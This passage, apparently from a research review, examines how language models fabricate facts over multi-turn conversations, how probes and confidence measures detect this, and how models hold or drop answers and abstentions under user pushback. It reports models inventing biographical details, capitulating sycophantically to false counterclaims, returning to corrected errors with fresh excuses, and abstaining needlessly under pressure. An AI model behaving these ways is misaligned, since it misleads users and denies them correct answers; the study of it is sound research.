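The drift score is 0.83, and the drift point comes after the third fact. Because the score always uses the most favourable split, short texts often get high scores by chance. Of the 126 ways to arrange five right facts and four wrong ones, 30 (24%) score at least 0.83.

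The real biographies were much longer. After Spataru and colleagues removed the biographies that were entirely right or entirely wrong, the rest had an average of 47 facts and an average drift score of 0.80. The average score for all 500 was 0.78. The researchers compared the scores with those of the same facts in random order and found that more than 40% of the biographies showed significant drift. GPT-4 had a similar average of 0.78, although more of its facts were right.

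The drift usually came early. In 37% of the biographies, the drift point fell within the first tenth of the facts, and fewer than 7% had ten correct facts before the first wrong one. The model often gave a few general facts, such as the person's occupation, and made up the rest. For example, it correctly identified one man as a rugby league player and then invented his career. Cutting each text at its drift point raised the share of correct facts from 45% to 82%, but also removed more than half of the correct facts. However, finding that point requires knowing which facts are wrong.

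This looks very much like the Brennecke conversation compressed into one paragraph, but the drift score measures only the order of the facts. A model that starts with the facts it learned best and then runs out of them would produce the same order, even if the right facts did not cause the wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues later found that running out of well-known facts was the main cause of this drift in GPT-4o's biographies.

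### What tends to follow a correct answer

The simplest check across turns is to count how often a model errs after a right answer and after a wrong one. *Old Habits Die Hard* reports these rates for three open models that answered series of short factual questions, ordered so that each was close in subject to the last. On the TriviaQA dataset, the models were wrong 32% of the time after a right answer and 44% after a wrong one. On a second dataset, Natural Questions, the figures were 62% and 74%.

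In both sets, therefore, the model was about 12 percentage points more likely to be right after a right answer, but the counts cannot show why. Neighbouring questions on one subject are likely to be about equally hard for a model, so right answers would cluster even if earlier answers had no effect on later ones. The carryover weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions. They take this as evidence that carryover depends on a coherent conversation, but shuffling also breaks up runs of easy and hard questions, which could have the same effect.

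*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing results on the same 48 reasoning tasks. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 68.8% of them when the conversation included its own earlier replies and on 89.6% when it started from a fresh prompt without them. Mistral-7B, a small open model, succeeded on 6.3% with its replies and 35.4% without them. Llama 4 Scout also did about 10 points worse with its replies, but that difference could be due to chance. Across all three models, 34 cases succeeded only with the fresh prompt and 5 only with the conversation.

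This is solid evidence that a model's own replies can do more harm than good. But the comparison keeps or removes all the replies together, so it can't separate the effect of correct replies from that of wrong ones. A few wrong replies could account for the entire loss. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes mathematics conversations in which a detail invented at one turn carried over into several later turns.

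### Help with answerable questions, harm with unanswerable ones

A verified history helped in the finance experiment, where every final question had an answer. Xie and colleagues found that answerable earlier questions made GPT-4o-mini less likely to abstain when the final question had no answer. Both effects could occur in the same conversation. If the user asks whether Brennecke knew how to prepare a printing stone, the earlier mention of her father the lithographer helps. If the user asks where she exhibited, the history contains nothing useful, but it looks like a conversation in which every question gets a specific reply.

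Conversation history can also both help and hurt in a different task. *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026) examines models that turn questions in ordinary language into database queries in several steps. When the models could see the history, they generally repeated their earlier kinds of error more often in the final query, but new kinds appeared less often.

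If both effects are real, the overall result depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a correct history raises the success rate on answerable follow-ups by *g* percentage points and lowers the abstention rate on unanswerable ones by *l* points, and a share *u* of the follow-ups is unanswerable. The change in the share of follow-ups that the model handles properly is

(1 − *u*) × *g* − *u* × *l*

which is positive as long as *u* is less than *g*/(*g* + *l*). If the history adds 10 points on answerable questions and costs 20 on unanswerable ones, it helps overall until a third of the follow-ups have no answer. In the finance experiment *u* was zero, so only the benefit could appear. Because users tend to move towards more obscure questions, *u* probably grows from turn to turn, and the same correct answer might help at the second turn and do harm at the third. The formula also treats a fabrication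 as no worse than a missed answer. Anyone who thinks it worse should put the limit lower.

For now, this is only a plausible way to reconcile the results. The benefit appeared when Qwen-2.5-7B read answers written by people, and the harm appeared when GPT-4o-mini read its own replies, some of which were probably wrong. Nobody appears to have measured both effects in one model.

### The missing experiment

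To measure them together, a researcher would give a model each follow-up question after five openings. One opening has no earlier answer. In the other four, the first answer is correct and confident, correct but hedged, wrong, or a statement that the model does not know. Half the follow-ups would have an answer that the model gives reliably in a fresh conversation, and half would have no answer. The four views imply different rates of fabrication on the unanswerable half, compared with the opening that has no earlier answer.

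| First answer in the history | Model defends earlier claims | Answering sets a pattern | Familiar subject suppresses "I don't know" | Training rewards guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | Little change | More fabrication | No change, or more if the history adds familiarity | No change |
| Correct, hedged | Little change | More, though perhaps less than after a confident answer | Same as after a confident answer | No change |
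| Wrong | More, especially if the question touches on the error | About as much as after a correct answer | About as much as after a correct answer | No change |
| Declined | Less | Less | Little change | No change |

The follow-up should name Brennecke in full every time, because "Where did she exhibit?" makes no sense without a conversation history. The confident and hedged answers should contain the same facts, and someone should check every claim in the correct ones. A sixth opening, in which the user supplies those facts before the model has answered anything, would show whether it matters that the model gave the facts or only that they are in the conversation. A seventh, with correct answers about somebody else, would help separate the effect of the pattern of answering from the effect of the subject's familiarity.

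The experiment would also need more questions than either of the controlled tests by Chen and colleagues. If a correct first answer raises the fabrication rate from 40% to 50%, a researcher would need about 385 unanswerable questions per opening to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Because the same questions follow every opening, an analysis that compares results question by question could use fewer. With 85 questions per opening, the rise would have to be about 21 points for the same chance of detection.

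No published study seems to have compared how correct and wrong first answers affect later, different questions, although several come close. The experiment with confident and hedged guesses, in which Gemma's abstention rate fell, used only wrong answers and asked the same question again. *Not One Belief* (2026) covers both right and wrong first answers, but it also repeats the original question. It gave Qwen2.5-7B the option to abstain after the model had answered a trivia question twice. The model abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong both times and on 62% of those it had got right both times. It may have abstained less on the second group because it knew those answers, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of having answered correctly. The same study found that starting a fresh conversation corrected none of 81 persistent wrong answers, which suggests that the conversation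 history wasn't preventing the model from answering correctly.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) has conversations that begin with a correct answer and others that begin with a correct abstention, but the user then pushes wrong suggestions instead of asking anything new. The conversations in *KnowMT-Bench* might be the easiest place to start, because they already lead up to a fixed final question that a researcher can also ask on its own, but the researcher would have to write a second set of final questions that have no answer.

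## Can the model tell that a later claim is unsupported?

When the chatbot invents an exhibition in Leipzig, its internal state may differ from its state when it correctly described the Harz plates. If so, the model contains a signal that the claim is unsupported, but its answer doesn't reflect it. A developer could use that signal to block the claim, or train the model to express uncertainty. If there is no difference, the developer has to check the claim against a source.

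Two findings suggest that a model might be able to tell supported claims from unsupported ones. In 2023, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when asked about them in a separate session, and many models' activations distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. But GPT-4 didn't have the original conversation in its input during the separate session, and a model can recognise Brennecke's name without having any support for a claim about her exhibitions. To tell that a claim in a follow-up answer is unsupported, the model needs a signal about that particular claim while the conversation is still in its input.

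### Token probabilities, stated confidence and probes

The cheapest measure of confidence comes from the token probabilities. For a reply of *n* tokens, researchers usually take the *n*th root of the probability of the whole reply:

confidence = P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *h*)^(1/*n*)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36 and the confidence is the cube root of that, about 0.71. Taking the root keeps long replies from scoring low just for being long. This confidence still measures how predictable the wording is, so it may be low for a fact the model reliably gets right but could phrase in several ways.

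A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, or whether its answer is true. The remaining option is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Researchers train the probe on replies already marked right or wrong, without changing the model.

AUROC is a common way to score all of these measures. It is the probability that a measure rates a randomly chosen wrong reply as less reliable than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) compared several measures on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

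| Measure (average AUROC of three models) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | TriviaQA (trivia) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Probe on averaged activations | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The probe did clearly better than the token probabilities on misconceptions, but only barely better on trivia, which is closest to questions about Brennecke. Stated confidence can be almost worthless in models of this size. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gave AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 in four open models.

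A probe may be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that draw on a real association from errors that don't. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association between the man and the city, but it has none to draw on when it says the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. To sort real errors this way, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

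In Llama 3 8B, detectors distinguished correct answers quite well from errors that involved no association with the subject, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For errors that did involve an association, like the one about Obama, AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not the result is true. Training the model to refuse was also less effective for errors that involved an association, with a refusal rate of 33%, compared with 82% for those that didn't.

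Brennecke is more like Johnston than Obama, so an invented exhibition might be fairly easy to detect. But errors without an association made up 94% of answers about the least popular subjects and 34% of answers about the most popular. A detector could therefore score well just by flagging every answer about an obscure person. Such a detector would also flag the correct answer that Brennecke's father taught her to draw.

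Larger models can also have the relevant facts and fail to use them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions that each described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one out. They also asked about the deciding facts separately. GPT-5.2, at its higher reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist 10.3% of the time, and in 53% of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly. That share ranged from 36% to 80% across eight model settings. When the researchers supplied both scientists' profiles, the errors nearly disappeared.

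So for many of these errors, the model had the knowledge it needed. The errors were still hard to catch: in a test on Llama 3.1 8B, detectors that used only activations or uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.66. The question about Brennecke's exhibitions differs in one respect. The model has no stored fact to overlook, so it would have to detect that the fact is missing.

### Confidence that comes from the conversation

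All of these measures can change when the input contains earlier text. Zhou and colleagues took 3,000 questions that came with a supporting passage and had another model rewrite each passage to include a plausible falsehood. They sampled 15 answers to each question without a passage, 15 with the correct passage and 15 with the false one. They measured uncertainty from the raw scores a model gives the *K* likeliest next tokens before the software turns them into probabilities:

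uncertainty = *K* / Σ(score + 1)

High scores therefore mean low uncertainty. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B had to name the US president. Without a passage, its uncertainty was 0.045, calculated from the five scores shown for its next token. With a passage claiming that "Oliver Trump" had won the election, the uncertainty fell to 0.033, and the model repeated the false name.

The researchers then looked at questions that a model usually answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the false passage. If the model had detected the conflict between the passage and its stored knowledge, its uncertainty should have risen. Instead, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B were more certain of their wrong answers than of their right ones, and the third model shifted less in the same direction.

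The chart behind this finding uses only the least uncertain tokens in each answer, so it could miss high uncertainty at an invented name. The probe results in the table above come largely from other datasets and are not broken down by type of passage, so they don't show that a probe would catch errors caused by a false passage.

A correct history has a different effect when it contains no information about the next question. In the example about the president, a neutral prompt with no facts lowered the scores, giving an uncertainty of 0.051, and Qwen replied cautiously. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that earlier text raises confidence mainly when it contains an answer.

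Conversations also affect calibration. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, found that common measures were poorly calibrated in dialogues where information accumulated, and that confidence did not reliably rise as it should have. A different group, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured the problem with the expected calibration error at each turn. They sort the *N* replies given at turn *T* into groups with similar confidence and calculate

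ECE@*T* = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of replies in group *k*. Here is an invented example with 100 conversations.

| Replies in the group | Average confidence | Right at turn 1 | Right at turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 54 (90%) | 42 (70%) |
| 40 | 60% | 22 (55%) | 18 (45%) |

At turn 1, the gaps are 0 and 5 points, so the error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2%. At turn 2, the gaps are 20 and 15 points, so the error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 15 = 18%. The error rises because the model is just as confident but less often right.

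In the experiment, a model answered a question and then received a persuasive reply, chosen at random from a set, urging it to change its mind. These are the calibration errors for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

| Measure | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 6.43% | 26.41% |
| Stated confidence | 21.96% | 41.72% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 22.87% | 32.47% |
| Probe trained on all turns together | 6.60% | 21.29% |
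| Probe trained turn by turn | 5.04% | 2.31% |

Rising confidence was a poor sign of accuracy. Across three datasets, Llama had replaced a right answer with a wrong one in an average of 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose.

The turn-by-turn probe's low calibration error of 2.31% doesn't show that it can tell right replies from wrong ones. In the invented example, 60 of the 100 replies at turn 2 are right. A probe that reported 60% confidence every time would have a calibration error of zero but wouldn't help find the 40 wrong replies. The researchers trained their probe towards the accuracy of similar replies at the same turn, so it may partly have learned how often Llama is right at each turn. They also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, which does depend on how well the probe separates right replies from wrong ones. It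 improved only from 22.17 with token probabilities to 20.01 with the probe. Lower is better, and a constant 50% would score 25.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated token probabilities for the later replies with only the original question in the input, leaving out the intervening conversation. Llama's calibration error then stayed between 7.0% and 9.4% at all five turns. The persuasive messages had evidently raised the probability the model gave to wrong answers, and removing them eliminated much of that effect. To use the same check on a follow-up such as "Where did she exhibit?", a developer would first have to replace "she" with Brennecke's name.

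In these conversations the user kept pressing the same question instead of following up with a new one. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, and it gives one score for the whole reply. If the chatbot repeats three true facts about Brennecke and invents a silver medal, that score doesn't show which claim is unsupported.

### Wavering after a wrong answer

If a model has some sense that its first answer is wrong, that might show in how it carries on. Deng and colleagues had each model answer a question and then continue for up to 20 turns in response to general prompts. The prompts began mildly, with messages such as "Great! Continue.", and became more demanding. A probe scored each reply for signs of fabrication, and the researchers looked for the sharpest swing in those scores:

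SpikeScore = largest value of |*S*ₖ₊₁ − 2*S*ₖ + *S*ₖ₋₁|

where *S*ₖ is the probe's score at turn *k*. Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.2| = 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 gives zero.

In Llama 3.1 8B, dialogues that began with a fabricated answer had an average SpikeScore more than twice as high as dialogues that began with a correct one. The measure also worked on new subjects. When the researchers trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on five others, SpikeScore had an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.79, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 for the same probe applied only to the first answer. Telling the models at the start never to contradict the user or point out errors made little difference, partly because they stopped following the instruction after four or five turns.

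In two of the dialogues, a model corrected its error and then returned to it. One model was asked to divide 14 cookies equally between two guests and answered 5 each. When asked to analyse the problem systematically, it correctly worked out that each got 7. After the user praised it and told it to keep going, it went back to 5, explaining that some cookies might be saved. Another model gave 2014 as the year the Secret Archives moved out of a library. It corrected this to the early 17th century, then returned to 2014 on the grounds that "moved" could mean "put online".

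This instability can be consistent with the first view, on which a model sticks to what it has said, because a model can waver and still return to its first answer. In five of the six dialogues that Deng and colleagues print, the model returned to its original error, often with a new excuse for it. It had given the right answer partway through these conversations, so the problem was not missing knowledge. The researchers chose the dialogues as illustrations, however, so we can't use them to estimate how often models return to an error.

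The SpikeScore result also doesn't show that the wrong answer caused the wavering. Models give wrong answers mostly to questions they have less information about, and they might waver on those questions whatever their first answer was. A researcher could test this by inserting a right answer in one dialogue and a wrong answer to the same question in another, then comparing what follows.

When Deng and colleagues extended the dialogues to 50 turns, detection stopped improving after 15 to 20 turns and then became slightly worse. They suggest that conversations with a correct first answer eventually drift into fabrication too, and so begin to show the same swings. That would be the Brennecke pattern, but they inferred it from the detector's performance and do not report checking the late replies for errors.

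### Can a probe follow a conversation?

SpikeScore relies on a probe's score meaning much the same at turn 10 as at turn 1. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, give reason to doubt this. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions in Gemma 3 27B, then replayed a conversation in which a model comes to claim that it is conscious. The probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic it scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation.

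These were extreme conversations, and a sober exchange about a botanical illustrator might not distort the probe's readings. But the readings went wrong on the topic of the conversation, which is what follow-ups are about. A probe that passes a test on general facts at turn 3 could still give misleading readings on claims about Brennecke.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether probes can detect from a model's activations, at every turn of a conversation, if the user has supplied enough information for an answer. It used 423 conversations with 1,661 labelled turns. In each conversation, the user gave the requirements of a task one at a time. The task might be a school mathematics problem, a short program or a sentence to write from data.

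Probes trained on single questions mostly failed. In the middle and later layers of three of the four models, where such probes normally work best, their AUROCs were between 0.20 and 0.55. A score well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank cases with too little information above cases with enough. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probes indicated that there was enough information before there was, usually one or two turns early.

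Probes trained on the conversations scored 0.925 to 0.935, but a turn's relative position in the conversation alone scored 0.934, because later turns are more likely to contain enough information. When the researchers compared conversations at the same turn number, the probes' average fell to between 0.79 and 0.81, while a simple classifier that used only the words in the user's messages scored 0.79. The activations contained the information, but the researchers could have got almost all of it from the user's text.

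The task was also easier than the chatbot's in one way, because a reader can tell from a mathematics problem that a number is missing but can't tell from "Where did Tilda Brennecke exhibit?" that no record exists. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer did little better than chance on one set of mathematics problems with missing information, though this shortfall shrank in some models when the researchers controlled for differences in wording. A developer cannot assume that a probe for one kind of unanswerable question will work for another.

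Kamiński and colleagues also had the model ask a clarifying question whenever the probe indicated that information was missing. This raised the share of conversations with a correct final result in two of the four models and lowered it in Qwen3.5-9B, from 76.4% to 69.3%. Better detection would not have prevented the drop in Qwen, which still succeeded in only 72.1% of conversations when the researchers replaced the probe with the true labels, so that the model asked exactly when information was missing.

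## Do models hold to an answer more firmly than to an abstention?

Studies of how models respond to pushback seem to conflict. Some find that models stick to a first answer despite good evidence against it, which consistency pressure would explain. Others find that models drop correct answers as soon as someone objects, which sycophancy would explain. Both should also affect whether a model holds to an abstention. Suppose a chatbot says it knows of no exhibition by Tilda Brennecke, and the user asks, "Wasn't there one in Leipzig?" Consistency pressure should help the chatbot repeat its reply, while sycophancy should push it to agree.

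### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found both habits in one experiment. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then described a fictional adviser, presented as another language model that had answered the same question, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with Gemma, disagreed or had its answer blanked out. In half the runs, Gemma could see its own first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

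Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of runs when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

In a simpler task, Gemma had to pick which of two numbers was even. It changed its visible first answer in 8.8% of runs when that answer was its own, but in 74.5% when the researchers had swapped in the wrong one, so it wasn't just copying the text.

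Authorship did seem to matter. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model, showing that answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of runs when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. But this prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which could have made Gemma rely on the answer less.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found more evidence for an effect of authorship. They placed the same answer either in the model's turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Six open models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on the measure of confidence. The researchers tested all four options for each question,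 including those the model would not have chosen, so the models were more confident in answers attributed to them whether or not they had produced them.

To judge whether Gemma overreacted to disagreement, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should become

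(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

That is a drop of 17 points, and the model should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreement moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would drop by 43 points to 37%, and the model would switch. Agreement moved Gemma's confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, which made the advice worthless, Gemma switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below about 77%.

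Sycophancy alone can't explain these results, because deference wouldn't depend on whether Gemma could see its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues also argue that a sycophantic model would overreact to agreement as well as disagreement.

GPT-4o had both habits too, but in a different balance. It changed a visible answer in only 0.7% of runs when the adviser's answer was blank, but in 83.8% when the adviser disagreed. The rate was only slightly higher when its own answer was hidden (87.9%), so seeing its earlier answer made little difference when the adviser disagreed. The models had to choose one of the options, so these experiments did not directly test abstention.

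### When the user objects

How often models change their answers depends on how the user objects. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4 to 11% of their answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34% when the user made a false counterclaim.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, challenged six models' correct answers in eight ways, including insults and false claims of expertise. Models that were more accurate at first did not always hold to their answers better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right more often than GPT-4o at first (85% against 78%) but less often during the challenges (63% against 71% on average). A system message setting up a friendly exchange reduced GPT-4o's average to 64%. This study did not test abstentions either.

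Pressure from a user can also make a model abstain more. Pagadala and colleagues found that Gemma abstained less after a confident wrong answer under its own name. They also tested messages in which a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. When the supplied passages didn't contain the correct answer, gpt-oss-120b abstained 41 percentage points more often than it did without such a claim, and Qwen3.5 21 points more often. Gemma's abstention rate barely changed.

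The wording changed along with the speaker, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who was speaking. A refusal to confirm the user's answer could also count as an abstention. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply agree with whoever insists. The extra caution also reduced accuracy when the passages did contain the correct answer. Under the same pressure, gpt-oss's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, and it lost more correct answers by abstaining than by agreeing with the user.

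### A correct answer and "none of the above"

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* directly compares answers with abstentions. It uses multiple-choice questions from two collections of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and from a set of real cases from JAMA medical journals. The first message to each of the 17 models offered two options, and each later message added a wrong option and asked the model to stick or switch.

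In one version, the first pair included the correct answer. In the other, the researchers removed the correct answer and offered "none of the above", which was then the right choice at every turn. A model succeeded on a question only if it chose correctly every time, so a model with a 90% chance of choosing correctly at each of four turns would succeed on only 66% of questions.

In a separate two-turn test, models that had chosen "none of the above" received a second message offering either the correct answer or another wrong one. They should have switched only to the correct answer.

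| MedQA | Kept the correct answer throughout | Kept "none of the above" throughout | Switched from "none" to a correct option | Switched from "none" to a wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.8% | 69.5% | 93.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 41.0% | 92.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.3% | 32.7% | 91.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 52.6% | 49.8% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% |
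| Average of 17 models | 41.0% | 25.0% | 65.7% | 36.3% |

Thirteen of the 17 models kept the correct answer more often than they kept "none of the above". Llama 3.1 8B was the clearest exception. On MedQA, average accuracy was 16.4 percentage points lower than when the models saw all the options at once, and abstention was 32.4 points lower.

The abstention figure is doubtful. The column that should list abstention rates with all options shown has the same numbers as the accuracy column for every model. It gives the largest Llama and Qwen 2.5 models rates of 61 to 74%, but elsewhere the paper describes their abstention in that setting as near or below chance. The true drop in abstention may therefore be much smaller for some models. The same problem affects the comparison for GPT-5.2, which reportedly lost 2.3 points in accuracy and 29.5 in abstention on the JAMA cases. The equivalent losses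 on MedQA are 0.8 and 21.0.

The final rates in the table above do not depend on that column, but they mix two kinds of failure, since a model may abandon "none of the above" or never choose it. GPT-5.2 switched to a wrong option only 4.2% of the time in the two-turn test. At that rate, it would have abandoned about 12% of its abstentions over three more turns, yet it kept "none of the above" on only 69.5% of questions. It had probably chosen a wrong option at the first turn on many of the others.

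The researchers use "blind switching" to mean giving up an abstention about as readily for a wrong suggestion as for a correct one. On average, though, the models switched to correct options nearly twice as often as to wrong ones. The two rates were almost equal mainly in the three larger Qwen3 models and the two smallest models tested. The three Qwen3 models' results look random. In both versions, they held their position on about 6% of MedQA questions and 12 to 14% of the others, close to the 6.25% over four turns and 12.5% over three that coin tosses would give. The cause could be a fault in how the test obtained or read their replies rather than sycophancy. Without these three models, the gap between the average rates for correct answers and "none of the above" widens from 16 to about 20 points.

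Choosing "none of the above" is also different from saying "I don't know", because a doctor who is sure of the diagnosis can choose it when that diagnosis isn't listed. The choice rules out only the listed options, not one that the user adds later. A model that has correctly chosen one diagnosis has already ruled out every other option in the question. Each new suggestion therefore needs a fresh judgement after "none of the above" but not after a correct answer, which could explain part of the gap without any sycophancy.

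### "Are you sure?" after an answer and after an abstention

A plain "Are you sure?" adds no new option, so it allows a fairer comparison. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 2,511 mathematics problems that had an answer and 2,600 that did not. They followed each reply with one of three challenges: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer repeated, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was never the right answer. They counted a reply to an unanswerable problem as correct if it gave no number and said or implied that there was no definite answer.

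| Model | Correct answers given up | Correct abstentions given up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5–0.8% | 10–14% |
| Phi-4 | 0.3–3.0% | 2.5–22.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 31–43% | 12–31% |

The ranges cover the three challenges. GPT-4o gave up correct abstentions far more readily than correct answers, even though two of the challenges suggested nothing new. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, giving up only about 2% of its correct answers but a larger share of its abstentions than GPT-4o did. Phi-4 gave up few abstentions unless the user suggested 36. DeepSeek's model kept its abstentions better than its answers, except when the user suggested 36. It then gave up about 31% of each.

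The unanswerable problems were harder for the models. GPT-4o was right at first on 97% of the answerable problems but only 41% of the unanswerable ones, so many of its abstentions may have been close calls. A model is more likely to reverse a close call, whether it is an answer or an abstention. DeepSeek's model initially abstained on just 18% of the unanswerable problems, probably the most obvious ones, which may be why it held to those abstentions so well. A better test would match answers and abstentions by how reliably the model gives each one in fresh conversations.

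Challenges also led some models to withdraw fabricated answers. Averaged over the three challenges, the share of unanswerable problems that DeepSeek's model handled correctly rose from 18% to 54%, and Claude's share rose from 42% to 48%. The shares for GPT-4o and Phi-4 each fell by one percentage point.

The wording of the user's challenge strongly affected whether Claude withdrew an answer. After giving a number for an unanswerable problem, Claude withdrew it in 34 to 46% of cases when asked one of the two forms of "Are you sure?" It did so in only 13% when asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", and often gave a different wrong answer instead. Both kinds of question gave Claude a reason to reconsider, but the second also offered a number to use.

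### Why both habits can appear in one conversation

Models stick to an answer under some conditions and drop it under others. Gemma never changed a visible answer when the adviser agreed or had no visible answer, but it often did when the adviser disagreed. The effect of an objection depends on the model, who makes the objection, and whether it includes an alternative.

The kind of position also matters, because an answer limits what the chatbot can consistently say next more than an abstention does. Once the chatbot has said that Brennecke drew plants for a living, it can't call her a sculptor by profession without contradicting itself. But if it has said "I know of no exhibition" and the user suggests Leipzig, it could agree that she exhibited there without contradiction, since it had said only that it didn't know of one. Consistency pressure may therefore protect an abstention less than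 an answer, even if it is equally strong in both cases. However, the two studies that challenged a model after it had abstained used only "none of the above" and mathematics problems with no definite answer, so they do not show how firmly a model would stand by "I don't know" about an obscure fact.

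## What changing the prompt, the history or the sources achieves

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the instructions, earlier turns or documents it receives before answering. Each change also tests the four views. If the chatbot stops inventing exhibitions once the developer removes its earlier replies, those replies were part of the cause.

### Telling the model that it may decline

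Xie and colleagues, who built the nine-turn conversations described earlier, also tried three prompts on six models with access to search. The first says that the question may be unanswerable, and that if it is, the model should briefly explain why and say "I don't know". The second adds five worked examples, three of which end in "I don't know", including one about the capital of the moon. The third makes the model label the question as answerable or not before trying to answer it, and adds that a difficult question isn't an impossible one.

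| Prompt (average of six models) | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly | Cost per correct response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 50.2% | 71.4% | 733 |
| Instruction | 60.2% | 69.9% | 555 |
| Instruction and examples | 63.4% | 69.6% | 584 |
| Label first, then answer | 61.5% | 69.9% | 664 |

The cost includes searches, so it probably fell because the models searched less for answers that don't exist. The averages combine results that differ widely between models. The plain instruction lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on answerable questions by 5.5 points. Adding the examples raised GPT-4o-mini's abstention rate from 53.2% to 67.1% but lowered that of the largest Qwen3 model from 68.8% to 59.9%. Even with the best prompt, the models answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

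These were single questions, and two of the prompts could fail on a follow-up such as "Where did she exhibit?" One prompt has a worked example in which "What is the weather like?" is declined as incomplete, and the labelling prompt contains only the current question, so the model could judge the follow-up incomplete under either. If the developer replaces "she" with Brennecke's name, the model could instead wrongly label the question answerable, because the labelling prompt counts documented history as answerable. Many of the test questions also had a visible flaw, such as a date in the future, which the Brennecke question lacks.

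Chen and colleagues tested prompts in conversation, using Qwen2.5-32B. Telling the model to "rely primarily on your internal knowledge" instead of the earlier turns barely changed its hallucination score (3.12% to 3.05%) or its factual score (22.05% to 21.89%). Having the model criticise and revise its own reply lowered the hallucination score to 2.90%, but it also lowered the factual score to 19.84%.

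### Dropping or summarising earlier replies

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tests stronger measures on 350 real conversations. Four models wrote new replies with the full history and with several reduced versions of it, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked best. It often matched or beat the full history, and the new replies were about 25% shorter. Replacing earlier replies with a placeholder lowered quality somewhat, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot.

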